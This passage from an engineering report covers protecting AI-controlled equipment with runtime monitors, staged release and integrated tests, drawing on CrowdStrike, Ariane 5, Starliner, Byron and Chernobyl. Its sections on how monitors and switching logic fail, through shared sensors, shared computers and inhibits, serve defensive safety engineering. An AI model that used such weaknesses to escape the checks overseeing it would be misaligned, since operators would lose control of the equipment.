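The new option avoids adding equipment where it would do little good. But the calculation requires an estimate of how often a shared software flaw will disable the protection, and that is hard to get from testing or analysis. This difficulty was a good reason for the original diversity requirement.

### Guidance and standards for AI

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which advises owners of industrial plants. Operational technology means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently. They write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not"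 make safety decisions in these systems.

Their main reason is that an LLM can produce plausible but false information and mislead the operators. Later models may do this less often, but owners would still need evidence of a very low failure rate. The agencies also note that engineers usually build some randomness into an LLM's output. A model that responds correctly to a scenario once may therefore respond differently the next time.

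The agencies accept some AI close to the process. They describe small predictive models inside local controllers that detect anomalies or help maintain a known safe state. Maintaining a safe state is close to a safety function, so the line between AI and safety functions is less sharp than the warning about LLMs suggests.

In voluntary guidance, CISA and its partners recommend that any process using AI be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds for when to do so. They advise owners to limit active control by AI unless a person is in the loop. They also advise testing first on dedicated equipment, then with real hardware outside production, and only then in the plant. Because adding AI creates new ways for the whole system to fail, they advise owners to add these to their safety procedures.

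International standards are less settled. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and the use of AI to design safety functions. As a technical report, it describes methods and risks but sets no requirements.

Its planned successor, TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Work on the requirements began in February 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. The requirements include architectures in which conventional protection guards an AI system. The comment period on a committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project entry, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Carmakers already have their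 own specification, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024).

### Shared parts

Critics of this view doubt that the protection is ever as separate as supporters assume. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a filter can suffer a common-cause failure with the AI planner if both use the same corrupted camera stream or map. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that shared memory, power supplies and processor scheduling can also cause such failures.

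Even a small overlap can make the protection much less effective. Suppose the truck's monitor and brakes fail on 1 demand in 10,000 when the AI makes a mistake of its own. If 1 in 100 of the AI's dangerous mistakes come from a false distance reading that also reaches the monitor, the protection will miss about 1 in 100 of them overall, which is about a hundred times the 1 in 10,000 rate.

Running the protection on the same computer as the AI is also risky. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the backup and the switching logic run correctly in every control cycle. A crash in a shared operating system can therefore remove the protection. One remedy, described in *S3A*, is to run the backup and the switching logic on a separate chip. For the network, CISA and its partners recommend sending data out to the AI system without giving that system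 permanent access to the plant.

Operators are harder to separate from the AI, because the same people often supervise it and provide the last line of defence. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI can lose the skills to run equipment manually and miss safety information that the AI has missed.

### The switch as a safety function

Hobbs and colleagues ask, "who checks the checker?" Supporters of Simplex answer that the switching logic and the backup are simple enough to verify. In practice, the logic tends to grow. For example, Auto GCAS must not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a system it relies on has failed. The pilot can also interrupt a recovery or switch the system off.

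These rules are sensible, because without them the backup could itself cause an accident. If the navigation system gave a false reading, for example, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. But each rule is also an inhibit, like the one that blocked the pumps at Turkey Point.

The system also needs rules for returning control. A switch that returns control as soon as the danger passes may alternate repeatedly between the main controller and the backup, so many designs keep the backup in control until the system meets a separate release condition. An aircraft may also have one backup for avoiding the ground and another for staying out of forbidden airspace. If both dangers arise together, the switch must select one backup, which may then violate the other limit.

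A backup can also receive a false indication that the main system has worked. In NRC's *Analysis of Public Comments on Branch Technical Position 7-19*, an engineering company describes a diverse system that monitors selected emergency equipment to determine whether to act. If a fault stops only some of the equipment, the monitored part may still start, and the backup stays idle. In response, the NRC staff restored a discussion of partial failures to their guidance and noted that operators may need longer to recognise a partial start that falsely indicates success than a complete failure.

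Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance adds complexity, parts that can fail and openings for attackers. They advise against it where a simple controller could do the whole job.

### Tasks without a simple backup

The truck's monitor needs only a distance and a speed. Recognising a pedestrian is much harder, and no short, verifiable program can do it reliably. Engineers can sometimes design the backup to make a simpler check, such as whether anything at all is in the way.

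*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety layer for cars in which a conventional program finds obstacles using lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The layer is certain to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if the obstacle's height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the program. With illustrative values of 0.01 for *k* and 0.2 metres for *b*, it would be certain to detect a child one metre tall up to 80 metres away, but an object 30 centimetres high only up to 10 metres away. The car must drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which detection is certain.

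This earlier design, Perception Simplex, cannot tell a pedestrian from a cardboard box, and it can only respond by stopping completely, which could cause a collision in fast traffic. It also would not slow down for a child on the pavement who is about to run into the road, because that requires recognising the child and predicting what the child will do.

In the newer design, the safety layer first reports which limit the plan broke to the learned system and requests another plan. It accepts the new plan only if the plan passes the same check, and otherwise uses its own safe action. Bansal and colleagues also let the safety layer use lane positions from the learned system, which safety standards normally prohibit because an error in the learned system could spread to the safety layer. Their proof for the exchange of plans assumes that the check never approves an unsafe action, that a safe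 action is always available, and that the car stays within the conditions for which the engineers validated the safety layer.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which the backup itself can be a neural network, because its proposed manoeuvres are checked during operation instead of being proved safe in advance. In designs like this, if the backup cannot find a new manoeuvre that passes, the system follows the last one that did. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands. But the checker still needs a definition of danger that it can calculate, such as one based on the distance between two aircraft. The difference between a pedestrian and a shadow does not provide such a definition.

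Some systems have no safe place to stop. Aircraft have to keep flying, so a backup may put them into a holding circle. A reactor's fuel still produces heat after shutdown and needs cooling. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing runtime filters focus on immediate dangers such as collisions, not on whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. A filter that keeps stopping an ambulance could prevent every collision and still cause the patient's death. This problem is harder for safeguards around AI agents, because many harmful actions involve no physical limit that a monitor could measure.

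A weak backup also restricts a good controller. The review *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) explains that such filters judge the controller's plan through the backup manoeuvre. If the AI plans to steer the truck safely past the wall but the backup can only brake in a straight line, the monitor will stop the truck anyway.

### Why the boundary needs an integrated test

Engineers often verify the parts of a runtime assurance system separately. They show that each part behaves correctly if certain assumptions about its inputs hold, and then check on paper that the other parts satisfy those assumptions. The method is sound, but a wrong assumption can go undetected at every step.

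In the truck example, the monitor's designers assumed that the brakes grip within 0.5 seconds. Suppose the brake supplier measured that time on an empty truck, and the brakes take 0.8 seconds to grip on a fully loaded one. The monitor acts at 7.9 metres, and both it and the brakes meet their specifications. But the truck now travels 4 metres and reaches 4.9 metres per second before it starts to slow down. It hits the wall at about 2.9 metres per second, even if it brakes as hard as an empty truck once the brakes grip.

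A test team can find this by loading the truck, commanding full acceleration towards a soft barrier and measuring where it stops. Other assumptions need their own tests:

| Assumption | Test on the assembled truck |
|---|---|
| The monitor does not depend on the AI's computer | Freeze or overload that computer while the truck is moving |
| A false reading cannot mislead both systems | Feed a wrong or outdated distance to the AI's sensor |
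| A power fault leaves the brakes available | Cut each power supply in turn |
| The switch works in every mode | Send a dangerous command during a self-test, a restart and the return of control to the AI |

This is much less work than testing the AI's full behaviour. On a straight path, full acceleration is the most dangerous command the AI can give, so the team can send that command itself instead of waiting for the AI to make a mistake. The test runs need to cover different speeds, loads, floors and modes. If the truck can also steer or lift goods, the worst command is less obvious and the team will need an analysis to find it.

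## The view that staged release and monitoring give better evidence

Advocates of staged release argue that every test site leaves out some real conditions and that nobody can list them all in advance. A warehouse test with a loaded truck and a soft barrier, for example, leaves out worn tyres, dusty sensors and staff who step out from behind the shelves. These advocates would put a new system into real use on a small scale, watch it closely, and then either widen its use or withdraw it.

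Companies that run large internet services rely heavily on this practice. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers, attributes most of the company's incidents to newly released software or settings. Tests before release miss some faults partly because the test environment differs from the real one. Artificial traffic can run most of the code, but it puts the system through few of the states that arise in real use, such as a partly filled cache. The tests of the Turkey Point sequencers similarly covered too few of the transitions from self-test to emergency response.

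### Shadow operation

The most cautious first stage is shadow operation. The new system receives the same inputs as the one in service and computes its responses, but nothing acts on them. Engineers compare the two sets of outputs and investigate the differences. A new trip controller could run beside the old one for months at almost no risk, as long as it cannot send signals back.

Google, which calls the method traffic teeing, warns that the two systems may still affect each other. If they share a cache, for example, each can use data the other has stored there, so the new system may look faster than it is.

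Shadow trials of controllers have a further problem, because the new controller's commands never change the process. Suppose an AI controller for a data centre's cooling plant commands slightly too little cooling. During the trial the old controller keeps the room at the right temperature, so the engineers see only a small, steady difference between the two controllers' commands. In service the room would warm up and the AI would react to the higher reading. The temperature might then settle a degree higher or swing back and forth, and the engineers cannot tell which from the trial. The trial also gives no information about the effect of a slow valve, because the new controller never moves one.

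### Canary release and stop criteria

In a canary release, engineers give the new version to a small part of the real system and compare that part, the canary, with the rest, the control. In Google's example, a new version fails 20% of the requests it receives but gets only 5% of the traffic, so 1% of all requests fail. That 1% may be hard to tell from ordinary errors in the figures for the whole service, so the engineers need separate figures for the canary and the control.

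Internet services suit this method because they receive so many requests. If a canary handles 5,000 requests an hour, a fault that affects 1 request in 1,000 will appear about five times in the first hour, and the chance that it doesn't appear at all is under 1%. A fault that affects 1 request in a million has about an 11% chance of appearing at least once in a full day.

The team should decide before the release what will stop it. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for websites, describes its process in *Code Orange* (2025). The team that owns each service must define which measurements count as success or failure, the order of the rollout, and what to do if a step fails. New software goes first to employees' traffic and then to a growing share of customers, starting with those on free plans. A failed step automatically starts a rollback to the previous version.

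Good limits are hard to choose because limits that are too loose let bad releases pass, while limits that are too strict cause false alarms that stop good releases and may lead staff to ignore the check or turn it off. Google recommends choosing perhaps a dozen measurements at most, and relying on clear signs such as crashes and failed requests while the canary is small. A canary released in the middle of the night will probably not reveal a fault that appears only under heavy load.

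Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation service Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. That is a large gain from one precaution, but preventing the other three quarters would require other methods.

### Raising a reactor's power in steps

Nuclear start-up also works in stages, but the stages are levels of reactor power rather than shares of customers. At 25% power, the core produces less heat than at full power, so if cooling fails, the fuel warms more slowly and the operators have longer to act.

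Some tests are possible only after fuel loading. The NRC's examples are closing the main steam valves against a high flow and a full load rejection, in which the turbine suddenly loses its electrical load. At each hold point, the agency wants the test team to look for disturbances, irregularities in the core and signs of instability, and to check radiation doses and releases. It also regards a very slow climb to full power as a possible sign of basic design problems or weaknesses in how the owner runs the plant.

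Watts Bar Unit 2 in Tennessee went through this process in 2016. Power Magazine's *Watts Bar Unit 2 Nuclear Plant Completes Power Ascension Testing* describes more than 40 required tests, with pauses at 30%, 50% and 75% of full power. In the last test, the staff rejected half the load with the reactor at full power. A transformer fire in the switchyard had interrupted the programme for about four weeks. The fire was also an unplanned test, and the reactor's systems responded as designed.

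The same approach applies when an owner wants to raise the power of a plant already in service. The NRC's *Generic Guidelines for Extended Power Uprate Testing Programs* describes how the agency's reviewers should judge whether the proposed tests show that the affected equipment will perform at the higher power.

Engineers running a canary release mostly wait for users to place demands on the system, whereas the staff at Watts Bar created disturbances themselves. Raising the power in steps limits the harm a fault can do, but much of the evidence comes from the deliberate tests at each step. The NRC also expects the test programme to cover standby systems, which would otherwise be idle at any power level.

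### The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that monitors computers for signs of attack. Its sensor, the part installed on each computer, runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024, an update crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to a U.S. House of Representatives hearing record. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations, and some emergency calls did not get through.

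The update contained detection rules, not program code. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a feature added that February to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. A definitions file allowed each rule to examine 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. If a rule examined the 21st, the sensor would read past the end of the list and crash the computer.

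Four kinds of check had failed to reveal the mismatch:

| Check | Why it passed |
|---|---|
| Automated tests during development, with 12 fixed cases | Every test rule accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never tried to read it |
| Stress test on 5 March | The test rule accepted any value |
| Four earlier rule releases in March and April | None of the rules used the 21st input |
| Automatic validation of the new rules | The validation program assumed that the sensor would supply 21 inputs |

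One of the new rules on 19 July was the first to look for a particular value in the 21st input. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company relied on the March tests, the validation program and the earlier successful releases when it sent the rules out at 04:09 UTC. It withdrew them 78 minutes later.

CrowdStrike already released its sensor code in stages. Its own staff received a new version first, then early adopters, then everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company classed detection rules as configuration and did not stage them. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, told the House subcommittee that CrowdStrike released 10 to 12 such updates a day and had sent this one to all customers in one session. The company released these updates quickly because attackers change their methods quickly.

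Withdrawing the update prevented further crashes but did not repair computers that had already crashed. Meyers (2024), in *Testimony of Adam Meyers*, said that staff and customers at first had to repair machines by hand, and that the company introduced automated repair on 22 July. By 29 July about 99% of the Windows sensors were back online.

CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list. Its tests now use a specific value in every field, and staff test every new set of rules before release. The company then releases the rules to successively larger groups, with time between releases to collect data. Customers can receive updates early, wait, or decline them, but those who wait go without the latest protection.

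Staged release would almost certainly have contained this fault, because the affected computers crashed soon after they received the update. Loading the update onto a single ordinary Windows machine first would almost certainly have caught it too, and comparing the two input counts would have revealed the mismatch months earlier. The case is strong evidence that staging limits the damage from a missed test, but weaker evidence that real use should replace the test. The four earlier releases had run in real use without trouble, which added to the company's misplaced confidence.

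### What a quiet year shows about a protective function

CrowdStrike's fault appeared quickly because Windows sends the relevant notifications constantly. The main objection to relying on staged release is that a protective function may go decades without a demand, so its faults could stay hidden throughout the rollout.

Suppose demands come once in 100 plant-years on average, and ten plants use a new protection system for a year. If the demands arrive at random and at a steady rate:

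- expected number of demands = 10 × 1 / 100 = 0.1
- chance of no demand at all = e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905

There is about a 90% chance that nothing will require the system to respond during the year, and a system that could never respond would then have the same clean record as a perfect one. If the engineers began by thinking the system was equally likely to be completely broken or perfect, a year without a failure should lower the probability that it is broken only from 50% to 0.905 / (0.905 + 1), or 47.5%.

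A partial fault is even harder to detect. The Turkey Point latch blocked a quarter of the signals from a sequencer's own train. A system with a fault like that has a 97.5% chance of running for a year without a failure, so a year without one should lower the engineers' estimate of the probability that the fault is present only from 50% to 49.4%.

Extending the trial helps very slowly:

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Plant-years needed | Time with ten plants |
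|---|---|---|
| See at least one demand | 300 | 30 years |
| Show fewer than 1 failure in 10 demands | About 3,000 | 300 years |
| Show fewer than 1 failure in 100 demands | About 30,000 | 3,000 years |

The last two rows assume that the system never fails during the trial. A team with a spare controller and a simulator might run the 300 demands needed for the last row within weeks.

Quiet operation gives much better evidence about false alarms. If the new system trips needlessly once every two years at each plant, the ten plants should see about five false trips in the first year, and the chance of seeing none is under 1%. This imbalance can mislead the people who adjust the system, because each false trip gives them a reason to make it less sensitive, while the operating record is unlikely to show whether the adjusted system would miss a real demand.

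Monitoring can provide some evidence from events that stop short of a demand. In the chemical plant example, a rise to 19 bar would show whether the three pressure channels agree, but not whether the valve closes at 20. Operators can also create demands on purpose at each stage, as nuclear staff do. This answers the objection, but only because the staged release then includes integrated tests.

### Faults that staging finds and misses

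Staged release works best on faults that appear often and visibly, and whose effects stay within the group that received the change.

| Fault | Likely result of a staged release |
|---|---|
| Crashes machines on an everyday event | Appears in the first group within minutes |
| Affects 1 request in 1,000 | Appears within hours if the canary is busy and has its own figures |
| Appears only under heavy load | May stay hidden until the last stages |
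| Builds up slowly, such as a memory leak | Appears only if a stage lasts long enough |
| Needs a later change in settings or data | Stays hidden unless the team stages that change too |
| Blocks the response to a rare demand | Will probably stay hidden unless someone creates the demand |

A Google outage in June 2025 shows how a later change can defeat staging. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that Google released new code region by region, but the faulty part never ran during the rollout because it needed a policy change to trigger it. Willison (2025) quotes the company's incident report, which dates the new feature to 29 May and the policy change to 12 June. Google did not stage the policy data, which spread worldwide within seconds and caused the code to crash in every region.

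### When rollback counts as protection

If a team relies on rollback to prevent harm, rollback is a safety function and has to work fast enough to prevent that harm. The pressure vessel in the earlier example goes from its trip point to its safe limit in 10 seconds. CrowdStrike needed 78 minutes to withdraw its update. Google had prepared an off switch in advance but still took up to 40 minutes to deploy it in June 2025, according to Cyber Security News. Where harm comes as quickly as in the pressure vessel and cannot be undone, a separate protection system has to prevent the accident, because rollback can only help prevent later ones.

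Staff also need access to the failed system. During two outages in late 2025, Cloudflare's own security systems kept engineers from the tools they needed for repairs. Cloudflare has since built backup access for 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using it on 7 April 2026.

After a rollback, the old version may no longer work with the systems around it. In *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, Google reliability engineer Hilton (2017) gives the example of a release that adds a column to a database. If the new program fails, the old one has to work with a database format it has never used. Hilton recommends first releasing a version that has no new features but can handle both forms of the database, then changing the database, and releasing the new features last. The team can then reverse either release without changing the database back. Rolling back an AI model could cause a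 similar mismatch if the software around it has changed.

Hilton advises teams to roll back first and investigate afterwards, because a hurried repair may make things worse. If a team has not rolled back for a few weeks, he also advises doing so deliberately, while the new version is working well, to check that the procedure still works.

An outage on 5 December 2025 supports this advice. Cloudflare (2025) explained that staff used a killswitch, a mechanism for quickly disabling faulty rules, to turn off an internal testing tool. The killswitch had worked in earlier incidents, but nobody had used it on this type of rule. The program skipped the rule correctly, then looked for the results the rule would have produced and failed because they did not exist. This error had been in the code for years. The failure lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for roughly 28% of the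 web traffic Cloudflare handles.

The killswitch command reached every server within seconds. An emergency stop often has to act that fast, so engineers cannot always apply it in stages. But they can test it in advance on each type of rule it may have to disable.

Rollback also requires an earlier version without the fault. Turkey Point had none to restore, because the latch error dated from the original design.

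## What integrated tests have found, missed and cost

Supporters of each view can point to failures that their method would have prevented. Official inquiries are a good check on such claims because investigators reconstruct what the engineers tested, what they left out and why. In two space projects, Ariane 5 and Starliner, the teams left out tests that would have revealed the faults. Routine tests at Byron, a nuclear plant in Illinois, could not have revealed the fault there. The Chernobyl accident happened during a test.

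### Ariane 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 37 seconds after the ignition sequence started, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The official inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, Lübeck and colleagues, 1996), traced the accident to guidance software reused from the previous rocket, Ariane 4.

The software ran in the inertial reference system, a unit that measures the rocket's motion and reports it to the main computer. One function aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight so that staff could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold, a feature they had used once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need the feature, but the project kept it, presumably to avoid changing software that worked.

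The function calculated a value related to horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value went over the limit. The unit then shut down, as its specification required after any software error. The backup unit, with identical hardware and software, had done the same a twentieth of a second earlier. The main computer read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

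Engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that could overflow. They protected four and left the other three unprotected because they believed the values were physically limited or had a large margin, and because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80%. Lions and colleagues found no evidence that anybody had checked this belief against a trajectory. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

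The tests had the same gap. The supplier tested the unit rigorously for environmental conditions, but never with the new rocket's countdown and flight path. The project also simulated many complete flights with much of the real equipment connected, but with a software model in place of the two guidance units.

The project originally planned to include the real units, fed with simulated sensor signals, but dropped the plan in 1992. It regarded the units as already qualified, and the test electronics could not produce signals precise enough to check navigation accuracy. Engineers could simulate failures of the unit only with a model. The real unit also ran in 1-millisecond steps and the simulator in 6-millisecond steps, which made connecting them more complicated.

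The board accepted these reasons as technically valid but disagreed with the decision. Even an imprecise simulation with the real unit could have shown the unit shutting down in flight, and the engineers could have calculated how accurate the simulation was. After the accident, a simulation with the unit's software and the actual trajectory reproduced the failure.

Four scientific satellites worth more than $500 million were on board. The aviation journalist Tim Furniss reported that their project manager, John Creland, said management had refused to approve a system test when it chose the Ariane 4 equipment. In another article, Furniss put the cost of the corrective measures at up to $320 million.

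### Starliner

Boeing built the Starliner capsule to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. On its first flight, an uncrewed one in December 2019, it missed an engine burn soon after leaving its rocket. It used so much fuel while controllers corrected the problem that it could no longer reach the station. According to NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020), the capsule had copied the time from the rocket's computer about 11 hours before launch, when the rocket had not yet set the correct time. The capsule missed the burn because its clock was hours past the scheduled time.

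Boeing and the rocket's maker ended their joint simulations when the capsule separated, before the burn due about half an hour after lift-off. In Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems*, the programme's manager, John Mulholland, says that running the test "a number of minutes longer" would have revealed the error. His team had tested the mission in segments because a single run from launch to docking takes more than 25 hours, but testing a segment that starts with a correct clock cannot reveal that an earlier segment leaves the clock wrong.

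The capsule had a second error. Before it returns to Earth, it discards its service module, which then fires thrusters to move away. The module's controller needed a separate map of its thrusters for this, but it had only the map for the joined spacecraft. The module could have struck the capsule and damaged its heat shield. When Boeing tested this part of the software, the real controller was in New Mexico for engine tests, so the team used an emulator, a program that imitates the controller. The emulator also lacked the correct map.

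As at Turkey Point, a visible failure led people to a hidden one. The clock error prompted Boeing to review the rest of the software during the flight. The real controller was back in the laboratory by then, and engineers re-ran the separation, found the separation error and sent a correction to the capsule before it came home.

NASA classed the problems as a "high visibility close call". By July 2020 the joint review with Boeing had produced 80 recommendations, according to NASASpaceflight. Of these, 21 concerned testing and simulation, including an end-to-end test before every flight.

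Later flights exposed a thruster problem that running the software from launch to landing would probably have missed, because a simulated thruster overheats only if the simulation includes heating. Three thrusters failed on the second uncrewed flight, in 2022. In June 2024, with two astronauts on board, five failed as the capsule approached the station, and it temporarily lost full control. The capsule returned without them. In February 2026 NASA declared the flight a Type A mishap, its most serious category.

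SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) lists the investigators' lessons, including the need for qualification tests that better represent mission conditions. Their report also describes a flaw in the ability of Starliner's propulsion system to tolerate failures during the return from orbit. The flaw had been in the design since early development, but nobody identified it until preparations for the 2024 launch.

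Staged release had produced a warning in 2022. But Aerospace America reported that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said inquiries into the earlier flights "often stopped short of the proximate or the direct cause". Some arrived at the wrong cause, and others accepted a problem as unexplained. Staged release gives little protection if the next stage goes ahead without a sound explanation of the last one's failures.

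### What Starliner's delay bought

NASA now plans another uncrewed flight for December 2026 or January 2027, and a crewed one by 2028. WUSF's *NASA and Boeing committed to Starliner astronaut missions after capsule fixes* (2026) puts the cost to NASA at about $359 million. That figure also covers certifying a new rocket for the capsule, so it is an upper limit on what NASA is spending to correct the faults. The delay also leaves the capsule fewer years to serve the station, which is due to retire in the 2030s.

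The root cause of the thruster failures was still unknown when the investigators' report came out in February 2026. By September, NASA had reported that ground tests and analysis traced the failures to the heat around the thrusters and to features of their design. Boeing has changed the service module to reduce the heat, and will redesign a valve whose seal deforms and impairs the thruster.

Despite the delay, there is not yet proof that the changes work. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026) reported in June that overheating in the thruster housings was still an obstacle to flight. The next mission will carry no astronauts because NASA needs data from it to judge the thermal changes.

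The software test omitted in 2019 would have cost far less. A simulation lasting little more than a day could have revealed the clock error before launch.

### The open phase at Byron

Power stations receive electricity from the grid on three conductors, called phases. A three-phase motor may overheat or trip if one is missing. On 30 January 2012 an insulator broke outside Byron Unit 2, and the phase C conductor came loose. The reactor shut down automatically, but its emergency equipment stayed connected to the damaged supply, and some of it tripped on overload. An information notice, NRC (2012), explains why.

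Two relays monitored each emergency supply. One measured the voltage between phases A and B, and the other between B and C. The plant would disconnect from the grid and start its diesel generators only if both voltages were low. In simplified form:

| Fault in the grid supply | A–B voltage | B–C voltage | Switches to diesels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three phases lost | Low | Low | Yes |
| Phase A open | Low | Normal | **No** |
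| Phase B open | Low | Low | Yes |
| Phase C open | Normal | Low | **No** |

A routine loss-of-power test removes all three phases at once, so it covers only the case in the first row. The plant could have passed it every year without anyone learning what happens in the cases in the second and fourth rows. Requiring both relays to agree guarded against false trips, but it also meant that one normal reading could block the response. At Byron, the operators worked out what had happened and opened the breakers by hand about eight minutes after the shutdown. The diesels then started as designed.

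Earlier events had given some warning. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, a phase was open for 26 days in 2007 before anyone noticed. Two neighbouring plants in New York state, FitzPatrick and Nine Mile Point, had a similar fault for about 21 days in 2005. These supplies carried little or no load in normal operation, and the routine checks relied on voltage. At Beaver Valley, the transformer recreated the missing voltage from the two good phases. Current was a better sign. The New York grid operator eventually noticed that one phase carried none while the other two carried 50 amps each.

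In 2016 seven NRC engineers petitioned the agency to order corrections. According to Utility Dive, they said that the flaw affected nearly all US reactors and that at least 13 open-phase events had occurred in 14 years. If all 13 were at the roughly 100 US reactors, each reactor would average about one per century. Atomic Insights' *What does the "open phase condition" petition mean for US nuclear plants?* (2016) reports that a few plants, such as Seabrook, were hardly vulnerable, that the affected plants had all shut down safely, and that the leading petitioner did not want reactors closed.

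Byron is strong evidence against relying on tests alone, but it also weakens the case for analysis. The standard for protection systems already required them to withstand any single failure, and it gave open circuits as an example. An engineer could have worked through an open circuit in each of the three phases on paper, yet reviewers across the industry missed the flaw for decades. Calculating the exact voltages was harder. An industry representative told the NRC after the event that a software company had developed a module to do this.

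The correction took eleven years. *NRC Bulletin 2012-01* (Federal Register, 2023) recounts that plant owners installed new detectors but at first only recorded what the detectors would have done. Some would have disconnected healthy supplies. The industry moved its deadline from the end of 2017 to the end of 2019, then let owners choose an alarm followed by manual action instead of automatic disconnection. About 65% of operating reactors adopted this option. The NRC had calculated that automatic disconnection would not make plants substantially safer, and it closed the matter in March 2023.

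This delay protected plants from false trips, each of which would have disconnected a plant from a good supply and left it dependent on its diesels. It is also a good argument for shadow operation, because the detectors were exposed to real grid disturbances for months or years without being able to do harm, and the engineers learned something that a bench test with artificial voltages would probably have missed.

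### Chernobyl and the hazards of testing

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, entered service at the end of 1983 with one safety feature unproven. If the grid failed, the turbine was supposed to keep supplying electricity to cooling pumps as it slowed down, until the diesel generators took over. Attempts to demonstrate this had failed because the voltage fell too quickly. The staff tried again with modified equipment on 26 April 1986.

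The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the IAEA, described the Chernobyl test in its 1992 report INSAG-7. The procedure called for the reactor to produce between 700 and 1,000 megawatts of heat. A grid controller who needed the electricity delayed the power reduction by about nine hours. When it resumed, the power fell almost to zero, and the operators could raise it only to about 200 megawatts. They ran the test anyway, with most of the control rods withdrawn.

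When the operators pressed the shutdown button, the control rods began to enter the core. Each rod had a graphite section below the part that absorbs neutrons. In the lower core, this graphite displaced water, which briefly strengthened the chain reaction. Boiling in the cooling water also increased the power in this type of reactor. The core was destroyed within seconds.

INSAG-7 put much more of the blame on the reactor's design than the group's first report had in 1986. It also recorded that a 1983 commissioning test at Ignalina in Lithuania, on a reactor of the same type, had already found the effect of the rods. The designers told other plants about it and said they would make changes, but they had not made them by 1986. The case therefore does not show that integrated tests are too dangerous to run.

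Postponing the run-down test until the reactor was in service made it more dangerous. By then the core contained a large amount of radioactive material, the grid needed the plant's output, and the next chance to run the test was perhaps a year away. The staff also treated the test as an electrical one, so reactor specialists had little part in reviewing it. A rule to abandon the test below 700 megawatts would have given the operators a clear reason to stop.

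Smaller accidents of this kind still occur. In February 2011 the staff at Millstone Unit 2 in Connecticut reduced the reactor's power to test turbine valves. They had rehearsed on a simulator, and every worker had a colleague to check each step. During the test a worker turned three switches the wrong way, more mistakes followed, and the power rose by nearly 8%. Lochbaum (2016), in *Problems with “Infrequently Performed Tests” at Nuclear Plants*, notes that nobody had made a mistake in the rehearsal, so it had not tested whether the checkers would catch one. He suggests that instructors have workers reach for the wrong switch on purpose in rehearsals.

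### The cheapest check for each flaw

With hindsight, every one of these flaws had a cheap remedy. The table also lists what somebody would have had to suspect beforehand.

| Flaw | Cheapest check that would probably have caught it | What somebody had to suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 guidance shutdown | Calculate the three unprotected values for the new trajectory | That a function with no use in flight could stop the unit |
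| Starliner clock | Continue the joint simulation to the first engine burn | Nothing in particular |
| Starliner thruster map | Wait for the real controller and repeat the separation test | That the emulator might differ from it |
| Starliner thrusters | Fire them on the ground in their housing, in the pattern used for docking | That they would run hotter than in the earlier tests |
| Byron voltage relays | Work through the relay logic for each open phase | That the grid could lose one phase and keep two |
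| Chernobyl control rods | Act on the 1983 measurement | Nothing, because the effect was known |

A calculation or a review of the logic would have been the cheapest way to find the problems at Ariane and Byron. But it would have worked only if somebody had picked the right variable or fault to check, and the Ariane engineers had considered the variable and dismissed it. A simulated flight with the real guidance unit would have cost more, but it would have exposed the Ariane error even if nobody suspected it. The best argument for whole-system tests is that they can reveal mistakes nobody is looking for, provided they include the real equipment and the real sequence of events.

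Analysis is more useful than repeated testing when the test plan omits a demand the system must respond to. Repeating Byron's usual test would not have helped, but a list of the ways a three-phase supply can fail would have shown what to add.

The evidence for separate protection is more mixed in these cases. Ariane's backup was a copy of the unit it protected, so both failed, and Chernobyl's shutdown system added to the surge it was meant to stop. At Byron, people in the control room provided protection that did not share the relays' flaw, and it worked, but it took eight minutes.

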